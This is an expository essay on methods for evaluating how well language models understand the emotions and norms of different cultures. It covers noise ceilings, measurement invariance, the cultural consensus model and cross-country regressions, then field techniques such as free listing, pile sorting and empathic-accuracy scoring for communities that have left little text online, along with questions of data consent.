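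The two standards can be far apart. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated language learners' speech. A single trained rater's scores correlated with the group's average at about 0.6, while a perfect scorer could have reached 0.99. A program that reached 0.8 would therefore beat a typical rater and still have room to improve. When people give ratings instead of picking a category, the limit for a perfect model is the square root of the reliability of the average rating. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this formula in a study of word meanings. If the reliability were 0.64, for example, the limit would be 0.8, and a model that correlated with the ratings at 0.6 would have an adjusted score of 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75.

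Different agreement measures can give very different pictures of the same labels. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three people labelled test questions, and in one language all three agreed on 84 percent of them. But kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25. This happens when nearly all the labels are the same, because people who give one answer to almost everything will often agree by chance. The German raters who answered "neutral" to most of CULEMO's questions would probably also show high agreement but low kappa.

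Estimating a ceiling also takes more raters than most tests have. If two out of three raters say that a message is sad, the best possible guess seems to be wrong a third of the time, but among a thousand raters the share who say "sad" might be 90 percent or 45. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied a collection of texts with an average of 3.41 raters each. Estimates of the share of a program's errors that no program could have avoided ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the method. (A share above 100 percent is impossible, so the highest estimate must be wrong.) Inoshita defends only the claim that the share is at least about a third. Many questions in CULEMO and CEDAR had only about five raters, so adjusted scores for those tests would be uncertain too.

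Noise explains little of the error in the largest recent test of how well models know local norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged how appropriate it is to do things like flirt or read a newspaper in various situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating. For a typical scenario, the models' estimates correlated with the real differences between societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the ratings and in the models' answers raised the range to 0.26 to 0.40.

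### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

A ceiling can't reveal a question that everyone in a country answers consistently but understands in an unexpected way. Patients in Yangon, for example, generally took pain in the heart as a sign of a medical problem, although the question was supposed to detect depression. Psychologists call a question measurement invariant if people with the same level of the thing it measures give the same spread of answers, whichever population they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition:

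F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the person's level of the quality, g is the population and F is the distribution of answers. If knowing g changes the distribution, the question is biased.

For a rating scale, researchers usually assume that

average answer = intercept + loading × level

and check whether the parts match across populations. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, explain what each check permits. If the loadings match, researchers can compare correlations between populations. To compare averages, they need matching intercepts too. Suppose, in an invented example, that answers to a question about tiredness rise by half a point for each point of depression in both A and B, but that the intercept is 1 in A and 2 in B, where most people do heavy farm work. Two people with a depression level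 of 4 would then answer 3 in A and 4 in B. Anyone who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in B were more depressed.

When answers are right or wrong, researchers look for differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. In an invented test of ten questions, they might look only at people who got seven right. If 80 percent of those in A but 50 percent of those in B answered question 3 correctly, something is odd about question 3. The standard method uses everyone's scores at once:

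log(p / (1 − p)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>s + b<sub>2</sub>g + b<sub>3</sub>sg

where p is the chance of a correct answer, s is the person's overall score, and g is 0 for A and 1 for B. If b<sub>2</sub> isn't zero, the question favours one group. If b<sub>3</sub> isn't zero, the advantage depends on ability. Biased questions distort the overall score too, so programs recalculate it and repeat the analysis. In a large sample even a trivial bias is statistically significant, and Fischer and Karl therefore advise looking at its size.

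The test takers can also be AI models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models a general knowledge test in seven. They found that some questions became easier or harder when translated, even after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Some mathematics problems had about the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved almost from one end of the ranking to the other. The mathematics rankings were similar in German and Russian (a correlation of 0.72) but much less so in French and Swahili (0.29).

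The arithmetic is the same in every language, so the translations or how the models processed them must have caused these shifts in difficulty. Questions about shame or grief may well shift more, since the scientific questions in the knowledge test kept their order of difficulty across languages better than the other questions did. The same analysis could show whether a few faulty translations explain why Gemma 3 scored lower on Japanese mathematics problems than on Swahili ones.

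To separate a hard question from a hard language, Dhar and colleagues had to assume that some questions were sound, and they used the quarter whose difficulty varied least between languages. If all the questions share a fault, such as equally clumsy translation into Japanese, the fault will look like an effect of the language. To find such a fault, someone who speaks both languages has to read the questions and ask people what they thought the questions meant.

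Emotion tests need another step because the correct answer can differ between countries. Researchers could first score a model only on questions that groups A and B answer the same way. If the model does worse for B on those questions, the cause may be the language or the instructions. If it does worse only on questions where the groups' answers differ, it is probably giving A's answers for B.

Comparing countries that used the same questionnaire in the same language also avoids translation problems. In the study of norms, people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered identical Arabic questions. None of the four models recovered the differences between the two countries' answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. This is better evidence of a real gap than most comparisons between languages, though it covers only two countries and the sample was largely students.

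Questionnaires about a model's own attitudes have a more basic fault. People who agree that they are talkative tend to disagree that they are quiet. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires by Meyer and colleagues, in which people's answers to such opposite statements had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For models, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81, because they mostly tended to agree with whatever the statement said. This casts more doubt on surveys of values in which models answered for themselves than on those in which they estimated what people would say.

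Researchers who find a biased question can drop it, or keep it and let its intercept differ between populations. Fischer and Karl add that researchers may also have to leave out a whole population or conclude that no comparison is possible. Dropping questions is risky in research on culture, because the questions that work differently across populations may be the ones on which the cultures really differ. Keeping only questions that work the same way everywhere could make the gap between populations look smaller than it is.

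Some psychologists think the requirement is too strict. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that it came from concerns about fairness in selecting individuals and is rarely appropriate for comparing societies. This objection is reasonable when a study covers dozens of countries, since flaws that vary at random will weaken a trend but are unlikely to create one. But if translations get worse for languages further from English, the flaws could produce the trend that researchers are looking for.

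### The cultural consensus model

Emotion tests usually count the most common answer as correct, even if the country has no shared answer. Anthropologists face a similar problem when they don't know the right answers to their questions or which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from agreement alone. This works because people who know a subject, such as the rules of tennis, give the same answers about it, while people who are guessing agree only by chance.

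The model calls a person's chance of knowing an answer their competence, D. Two people give the same answer if both know it or if luck makes them agree, so with L options the share of matching answers is

M = D<sub>1</sub>D<sub>2</sub> + (1 − D<sub>1</sub>D<sub>2</sub>) / L

Rearranging this gives the match corrected for guessing:

D<sub>1</sub>D<sub>2</sub> = (LM − 1) / (L − 1)

Suppose each question has four options and any two locals give the same answer 70 percent of the time. The corrected match is (4 × 0.70 − 1) / 3 = 0.6. If all the locals are equally competent, each has a competence of √0.6, or about 0.77. In practice competence varies, but three or more people form enough pairs to estimate each person's competence separately. The method then estimates the answer key by giving more weight to the answers of more competent people.

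We can now add an AI model as another respondent. If its answers match the locals' 55 percent of the time, the corrected match is (4 × 0.55 − 1) / 3 = 0.4. Dividing that by the locals' competence, 0.77, gives about 0.52. This means the model can give roughly half of the local answers without guessing, compared with about three quarters for a typical local.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Its estimates of the students' competence, made without the answer key, correlated at 0.93 with estimates made using the key. The method recovered the right answer to all but one question, which it got wrong because most students believed the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most people in a village could easily be wrong about a film, but it is harder to see how they could be wrong about what counts as rude there.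 They could still agree on what a widow ought to feel even if some widows privately feel relieved.

The method works with few people when they know the subject well, which makes it attractive for small communities. At an average competence of 0.7, nine informants are enough to classify 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent confidence.

The cultural consensus model assumes that everybody shares one set of answers, that people answer independently, and that the questions are about equally hard. To test the first assumption, researchers run a factor analysis, which looks for the patterns that best explain who agrees with whom. If people do share one set of answers, the strongest pattern should be several times stronger than the next, and nobody's competence score should be negative.

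In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The strongest pattern explained 69 percent of the variation and the next 8 percent, and average competence was 0.82. When people sorted the same diseases by whether they called for hot or cold medicines, the two strongest patterns explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative values. The community had no shared answers about which diseases need hot or cold medicine, even though this might sound like a typical local belief. A bad score on such questions would therefore not mean that a model had misunderstood anything.

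Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the idea to AI. They added 60 simulated respondents to World Values Survey data from ten countries by giving ten models, including GPT-4o, six prompts each. Some models agreed with the consensus more than the average person did on some subjects, such as economic values. People agreed with it more than any of the models did on happiness, migration, social trust and several other subjects.

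They also estimated an answer key from the models' answers alone. On corruption and religion, this key matched the human key on at least 80 percent of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness in the five less ethnically diverse countries, it matched on only 36 percent, and the models agreed with one another much less than people did.

These results are hard to interpret as measures of knowledge. The consensus model is meant for questions with a shared answer, but how happy somebody is or how much God matters to them varies from person to person. The formula for competence also drops minus signs, so a respondent who consistently contradicted the consensus could look competent. A better test would ask both people and models what most people in the country would say or feel.

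Adding many models at once is also a problem because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, which breaks the assumption that respondents answer independently. Sixty models would have limited influence on the results of a large national survey, but if they were added to a survey of 20 villagers, their answers would largely determine what counted as the villagers' culture. The answer key should therefore come from people alone, and each model should be scored against it separately.

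### The gradient test

A real gap between two countries still doesn't show that distance from the training populations caused it. To test that, researchers can estimate how adjusted scores change across many populations:

adjusted score = a + b × cultural distance + c × log(amount of text) + error

The amount of text enters as a logarithm because a model probably learns less from the tenth million pages than from the first. Suppose b is −0.5 and c is 0.03, using a base-10 logarithm. Then a country at a cultural distance of 0.2 from the United States would score 0.10 lower than the United States with the same amount of text, and ten times as much text would raise its score by 0.03.

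| Result | Hypothesis it supports |
|---|---|
| b clearly negative, c near zero | Cultural distance reduces understanding, however much text there is |
| b near zero, c clearly positive | Too little text reduces understanding, whatever the culture |
| Both near zero, scores similar | Models understand everyone about equally well |
| Both near zero, scores vary widely | Something else matters, such as schooling or how much people say |

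An estimate counts as "near zero" only if it is precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect, and seven countries are too few for that. With seven countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, or 0.81 if the regression includes a second predictor, whereas 0.28 is enough with 49 countries. One unusual country, such as Germany in CULEMO, can also reverse the result. Extra questions or raters make each country's score more accurate but don't increase the number of countries.

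The two predictors, cultural distance and the amount of text, also tend to be correlated. If the correlation is −0.8, researchers need about 2.8 times as many countries, or 1 / (1 − 0.8²), to get the same precision as with uncorrelated predictors. Neighbouring countries that share a language and a history add less information than the same number of unrelated countries.

Some studies have tested the amount of text and distance together as predictors, but for other outcomes and with distance between languages instead of cultures. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured how closely a Qwen model's internal "assistant" character in each language resembled its English one. A language's share of Common Crawl predicted the resemblance, and adding the difference between its vocabulary and English did not significantly improve the prediction. In *Evaluating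 Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), the size of a language's Wikipedia was the best predictor of how much three models knew about the language, while distance from English came third. The amount of text has therefore been the better predictor so far, but it may matter more for learning facts about a language than for working out why somebody is upset.

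A model's score may also depend on the question format. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, tested whether ten models knew which words people use in each country, such as *coche* or *carro* for a car. When the models answered yes or no about one word at a time, their scores were generally more closely related to how much digital material a country had. When they picked words from a list, their scores were more closely related to how much the country's vocabulary differed from Spain's. Equatorial Guinea came last with the yes-or-no questions and third with the lists. A pattern across countries that appears in only one format could be caused by the format.

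The study of everyday norms covers 85 societies, enough for a proper test. Eriksson and colleagues first removed each society's tendency to give high or low ratings overall, which deals with one common failure of invariance. All four models then made smaller errors where the United Nations' Human Development Index was higher, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. But more developed societies also had more typical norms, and people there distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Adjusting for these two differences removed most of the link between development and error, and in some analyses all of it.

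Whether that refutes the gradient depends on what the adjustments removed. If ratings in poorer societies are less spread out because people there found the questionnaire confusing, adjusting for the spread removes a measurement error. Adjusting for unusual norms is harder to justify, because a model that knows nothing about a society and guesses the world average will make its largest errors where norms are unusual, and those errors are a gap in understanding. The adjustment shows that poverty itself probably isn't the cause of the gradient, but the model would still make worse guesses about people with unusual norms.

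Development also differs from both cultural distance and text, so the study can't separate the hypotheses in the table. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) has the same limitation. It found smaller errors in countries with more internet users and higher incomes, though internet use and income each accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation.

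A better study would include countries where distance doesn't predict the amount of text, such as Japan and Malta. Countries that share a language would help too, but researchers would have to count the text each population wrote. Common Crawl sorts pages by language, so a study that relied on its counts would attribute all the English text written by Americans to a village in Kenya.

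## How to study people who have left little text online

To test whether models understand people less well the further they are from the training populations, researchers need scores from places that have left almost no text, and most existing tests don't cover these places. In a village of 400 farmers whose language hardly appears online and where many adults cannot read, for example, researchers would have to learn what the villagers call their troubles, record some of them talking, and find out what those speakers felt and needed. Anthropologists and psychologists have methods for each step, and most of these methods need little or no writing.

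### Choosing the questions and the people

Outsiders who choose the topics will probably ask about depression and may miss quarrels over school fees. It would be better to ask a health worker, a women's savings group and some elders what people come to them about. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in India that began this way. Five civil-society organisations explained what people ask, and paid speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. One writer had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children and asked whether it was true. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a newborn immediately but hospital doctors prevent it.

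These questions were not a random sample of what Indians wonder about. The researchers' examples influenced the writers, who wrote several questions about rat bites after seeing one about a snakebite. Fourteen of the 15 writers had at least some university education, and all used chatbots regularly. In the village, researchers could list every household and draw names by lot, separately for men and women and for young and old. Nobody should need an email address to take part, which women needed in the Afghan trial.

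### Free listing and pile sorting

Interviewers can find local categories through free listing, which means asking people to name everything that belongs to a subject. Gervais (2024), in *Sentiments Organize Affect Concepts in Yasawa, Fiji*, asked ten villagers for all the ways a Fijian might feel towards another person. A dictionary would have been a poor substitute because the most widely used one dates from 1941 and the island's dialect differs from standard Fijian as much as English does from German.

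According to *More Similar than Different?*, a study of how Latino immigrants in Florida describe depression, free listing rests on three assumptions: people mention familiar items first, people who know more list more, and the items listed most often are locally prominent. Researchers can combine order and frequency in one number. If someone lists L words, the word in position R scores

(L − R + 1) / L

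The first of a person's five words scores 1, the last scores 0.2, and a word the person leaves out scores 0. A word's salience is its average score across everybody.

People may mention a shameful problem last or not at all, however common it is, so researchers should also spend time in the village. For *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition*, a researcher asked Tsimane' people in Bolivia what a person needs to live a good life. Their lists supplied 37 of the 38 items for the next stage. The researcher added the other item, a hunting charm, after observing daily life.

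Pile sorting shows which words people consider similar. For *Veteran-centered barriers to VA mental healthcare services use*, 29 American veterans sorted 46 cards into as many piles as they liked and gave each pile a title. The cards showed items from earlier free lists. The similarity of two words is the share of people who put them in the same pile. If 18 of 24 villagers put "tired" with "mourning", the similarity is 0.75. A program can then draw a map with similar words close together.

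Word cards don't work for people who can't read. The researcher who worked with the Tsimane' tried pictures, but he dropped the task because people understood it poorly. An interviewer could instead read out three words at a time and ask which two belong together. Thirteen words make 286 possible sets of three, but 26 well-chosen sets cover every pair once.

Participants should probably sort items alone. *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone* first had a group of traditional healers sort 30 local signs of distress, but this went badly enough that the study left out the results and switched to individuals. Groups are more useful for free listing, since people remind one another of words. *Adaptation and feasibility of WHO PM+ for adolescents living with HIV*, a plan for a study in South Africa, uses groups for this reason.

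In Fiji, villagers used different words for feelings about a person, such as love or respect, than for feelings caused by an event. When they sorted the words, the main dimensions were communion (roughly, closeness to others) and power, whereas valence and arousal had organised the emotion words in most language families. Gervais also found that love and hate can produce the same emotion in opposite situations. A man might be happy about his cousin's good harvest and his enemy's bad one. A test question about how he would feel after a failed harvest would have no correct answer unless it specified whose harvest had failed.

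Gervais was testing a theory he had helped develop, which predicts that attitudes to people organise emotions, and he began by asking about feelings towards another person. That could have made relationships seem more important than they are. In the invented village, an interviewer could start with a broader question, such as what troubles people have and how they talk about them.

### Empathic accuracy

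Free lists and piles help researchers write sensible questions, but they don't show what a particular person felt at a particular moment. The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to measure how well people infer this, a skill he called empathic accuracy. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Researchers film someone in a conversation. That person then watches the film, which stops at certain points, and reports what they were thinking and feeling at each one. Other people watch the film with the same stops and guess what the person was thinking and feeling. Independent judges compare the guesses with the reports.

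In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, a guess earned 2 points if its content was essentially the same as the report's, 1 if it was similar and 0 if it was different. The score was

100 × points earned / points possible

Men scored about 20 percent when guessing their partners' thoughts, so a score of 30 percent would not necessarily be bad for a model.

In a simpler version, the speaker turns a dial to show how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was, and the guessers use a dial to estimate this. This version needs less translation but tests only how well they judge pleasantness, which is probably the easiest part for a model. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that used both versions, and scores on the two were uncorrelated. They also report that guessers rely more on what people say than on their faces and gestures, which makes Ickes's version suitable for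 models that see only text.

In the village, a woman could record an interview in her own language about a recent trouble. She would then listen to the recording and say at each pause what she had felt and what she had wanted from the listener. Asking what she had wanted bears directly on how to help her. That question may also be easier to answer than the one about feelings, because *What we can learn about emotion by talking with the Hadza* (Hoemann et al., 2023) concludes that inner feelings may not organise emotion everywhere. *The Ethnography of Emotions* (Le Guen, 2009), a guide for fieldworkers, recommends learning how local people connect emotions with the body, which would help the interviewer understand an answer about a heavy chest.

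The woman's own report is a better answer key than a vote among people who have never met her, even though she may hide something from the interviewer or remember her feelings differently an hour later.

### Scoring a model and an outsider

Three guessers could use the same transcript: a woman from a neighbouring village who speaks the language but doesn't know the speaker, an outsider from the capital, and the model. The outsider and perhaps the model would need a translation. Each would guess in one sentence at every stop, so that the judges can't recognise the model by the length of its answers. If opacity of mind, the view that no one can know what another person is thinking, makes guessing aloud rude, people could guess in private.

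Suppose ten speakers each stop at eight points, which makes 80 moments and 160 possible points. The neighbour earns 64 points (40 percent), the outsider 32 (20 percent) and the model 48 (30 percent). The model has covered half the distance between them:

(30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

Researchers should also score every guess against a different speaker's report. If a model that scored 30 percent against the correct reports still scores 15 percent, half of its original score came from guesses that would fit almost anyone, such as "she is worried about her family".

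The study would also have to run in Ohio, with a local guesser there, because an understanding gap can't be measured from a single village. If the model scored 38 percent in Ohio and the local guesser scored 40, the model would fall short by 2 points there, compared with 10 in the village.

Studies of people who write a lot online have already made parts of this comparison. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans to label the emotions in their own social media posts. Five models and two groups of people then labelled the same 729 posts. People in one group shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and people in the other differed from the writer in at least two of these. In the table, precision is the share of a guesser's labels that the writer had also chosen, recall is the share of the writer's labels that the guesser also chose,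 and F1 combines the two.

| Guessers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models found more of the writers' emotions than even people similar to the writers did, but the models' labels were no more likely to be right. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race helped only marginally.

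*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini inferred speakers' emotions from transcripts of personal stories at least as accurately as 127 students, including those who watched the videos. This result may not hold in the village, where the models might lack both the language and the background.

A model can also agree with observers and still be wrong about the person. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, found that GPT-4's readings of people's descriptions of events were closer to other readers' judgements than to the writers' own. GPT-4 is old now, but the result is a good reason to score newer models against the speaker's own judgements as well as her neighbours'.

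### Thick evaluations and judges who explain themselves

After guessing what the woman feels, the model should write a reply to her, and people who live as she does should judge it. Researchers would learn little about what was wrong from a score of 1 to 5. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing from Geertz's thick description and letting communities decide what to judge and how. They held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India about AI-generated pictures of their own cultures.

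The participants complained of five kinds of fault. A picture could be factually incorrect, like those that got Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower wrong. It could leave out something important, such as the beaches of an island country. It could show clothes from the wrong region. It could be incoherent, like one in which women at the Press Club, where people go to protest, wore jewellery as if for a picnic. It could also have the wrong connotations. Many Pakistani men have beards, but a set of pictures in which every man had one looked like a foreigner's stereotype.

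A reply to the tired woman could have the same faults. It might name a clinic that has closed, leave out her mother-in-law, or recommend a dance class to someone in mourning. The workshops covered only pictures, so villagers might have other complaints about text.

Participants looked at pictures alone before the workshop and then discussed them for about four hours. Discussion helped because people from the same country often didn't know one another's customs. Pakistanis from Lahore and Karachi didn't know that people in Skardu celebrate the festival of Nauroz with egg-breaking contests. Some disagreements remained, such as whether pictures of Pakistan should be flattering or include the stray cats and electricity poles. In the village, judges should record their verdicts before discussing them, since the cultural consensus model requires independent answers and a respected elder could sway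 the others.

Samiksha collected explanations on a larger scale by having 23 native speakers record a voice note for each rating. They judged answers from three models, and two AI judges rated the same answers. The AI judges gave nearly everything high marks. Their ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. People marked answers down for missing information and small errors that the AI judges overlooked, and they preferred a different model from the one GPT-4o rated highest. Some of the low correlation may come from differences among the people, but it is far too low for an AI judge to replace the villagers.

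Automatic scores for newer models can also be misleading. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested models on Hindi, Telugu and Kannada typed in Latin letters. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.73 and 0.84 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which looks acceptable, but native speakers found failures that the scores had hidden. Each language had only one evaluator, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

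Other tests have involved communities less or asked less of the model. Hamna and colleagues note that AfriMed-QA, a medical test that drew on several groups of people in Africa, uses only short-answer and multiple-choice questions. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) found that five freely downloadable models did well on several safety tasks but worse on Indian cultural knowledge. Neither kind of test can show whether a worried mother would find a model's reply useful.

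### What could go wrong

Small populations limit precision. The eight moments from one speaker resemble one another, so precision depends more on the number of speakers than on the number of moments. If the difference between the model's and the outsider's scores varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten speakers give a margin of error of about 11 points. Forty speakers reduce it to about 5, but that is a tenth of the village. In a village this small, people may also recognise a speaker by her voice or her story. Somebody else could re-record her words, and the judges could come from another village, but people could still recognise a well-known event.

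A model may do badly with recorded speech because the speech recognition software made errors or because the model misunderstood what the person said. To separate these problems, researchers could test the model on a transcript typed by a person and on one produced by software. If it scored 30 percent with the first and 12 percent with the second, speech recognition would account for the 18-point difference. Testing the model on a careful English translation would show how much of the remaining error came from the language.

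Once researchers publish test questions, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, calls for native speakers to write the questions and for checks on whether the questions have leaked. The village could publish a few examples, keep the rest private, and write new questions every year. A model that did much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones was probably trained on the old ones.

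The questions themselves can be cheap. Samiksha paid 10 rupees for each, so all 810 cost less than 100 dollars, although training and supervising the writers cost more. Fieldwork is slower. In Sierra Leone, a pile sort took 77 minutes on average and an interview took 96. At that rate, 12 sorts and 40 interviews would take about 79 hours, not including transcription and translation.

Judges may also praise a model to please the researcher. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that people seeking support tend to rate how well a reply understood them near the top of the scale. Their ratings agreed poorly with experts' (0.11, where 1 is perfect) and somewhat better with those of ordinary online workers (0.33). Samiksha's workers became more critical once they understood that nobody was testing them. Researchers could also include deliberately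 bad replies and distrust the ratings of any judge who rates those highly.

### Whether to supply the data at all

A community may reasonably refuse to be studied. Under the principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, a people should control data about itself, including who may use it and for what. Individual consent is not enough on this view, because one woman's account of a funeral also reveals things about her relatives. But if consent is collective, a council of elders might agree on behalf of a widow who would rather keep quiet, or silence one who wants to speak. Requiring both individual and collective consent would protect the widow who wants to keep quiet, but the council could still silence the one who wants to speak.

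Consent is also hard to withdraw, because a village that deletes its recordings can't easily remove what a model has already learned from them.

Better understanding could do harm. Hodges and colleagues point out that people can use accurate inferences about others' thoughts and feelings to exploit them as well as to be kind. One early study found that people were more accurate about those they found attractive, probably not out of selfless concern. A moneylender or a political party could exploit the villagers with a model that can infer what they are ashamed of. If speech recognition worked in the villagers' language, a government with few officials who speak it might also find it much easier to monitor phone calls.

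But staying out has risks too, because the villagers' children will probably use chatbots anyway, and without a test nobody may notice that the models misunderstand them. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) presents a model built for Luganda, a language of Uganda. It warns that the dominance of foreign commercial models could marginalise African languages, and argues that communities can build their own models. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) names two community-led initiatives that use technology to preserve languages, Te Hiku Media in New Zealand and Masakhane in Africa.

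Building a model locally does not guarantee local control. Pearl-Chat was released under an open licence to keep it available to future generations, but such a licence also lets a foreign company use it. Whether a community accepts this may depend on whether it cares more about keeping its language alive or avoiding surveillance.

The case for supplying a test is stronger than for supplying training data. A test might need only a few hundred recorded moments, and the village could keep them on its own computer, run downloadable models there and publish only the scores. Testing a commercial model is riskier because the questions usually have to go to the company's servers, so the village would need a contract that forbids the company from keeping them or training on them. Even then, a low score helps the villagers only if a developer acts on it, so they could ask for that commitment before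 they agree to any recording.
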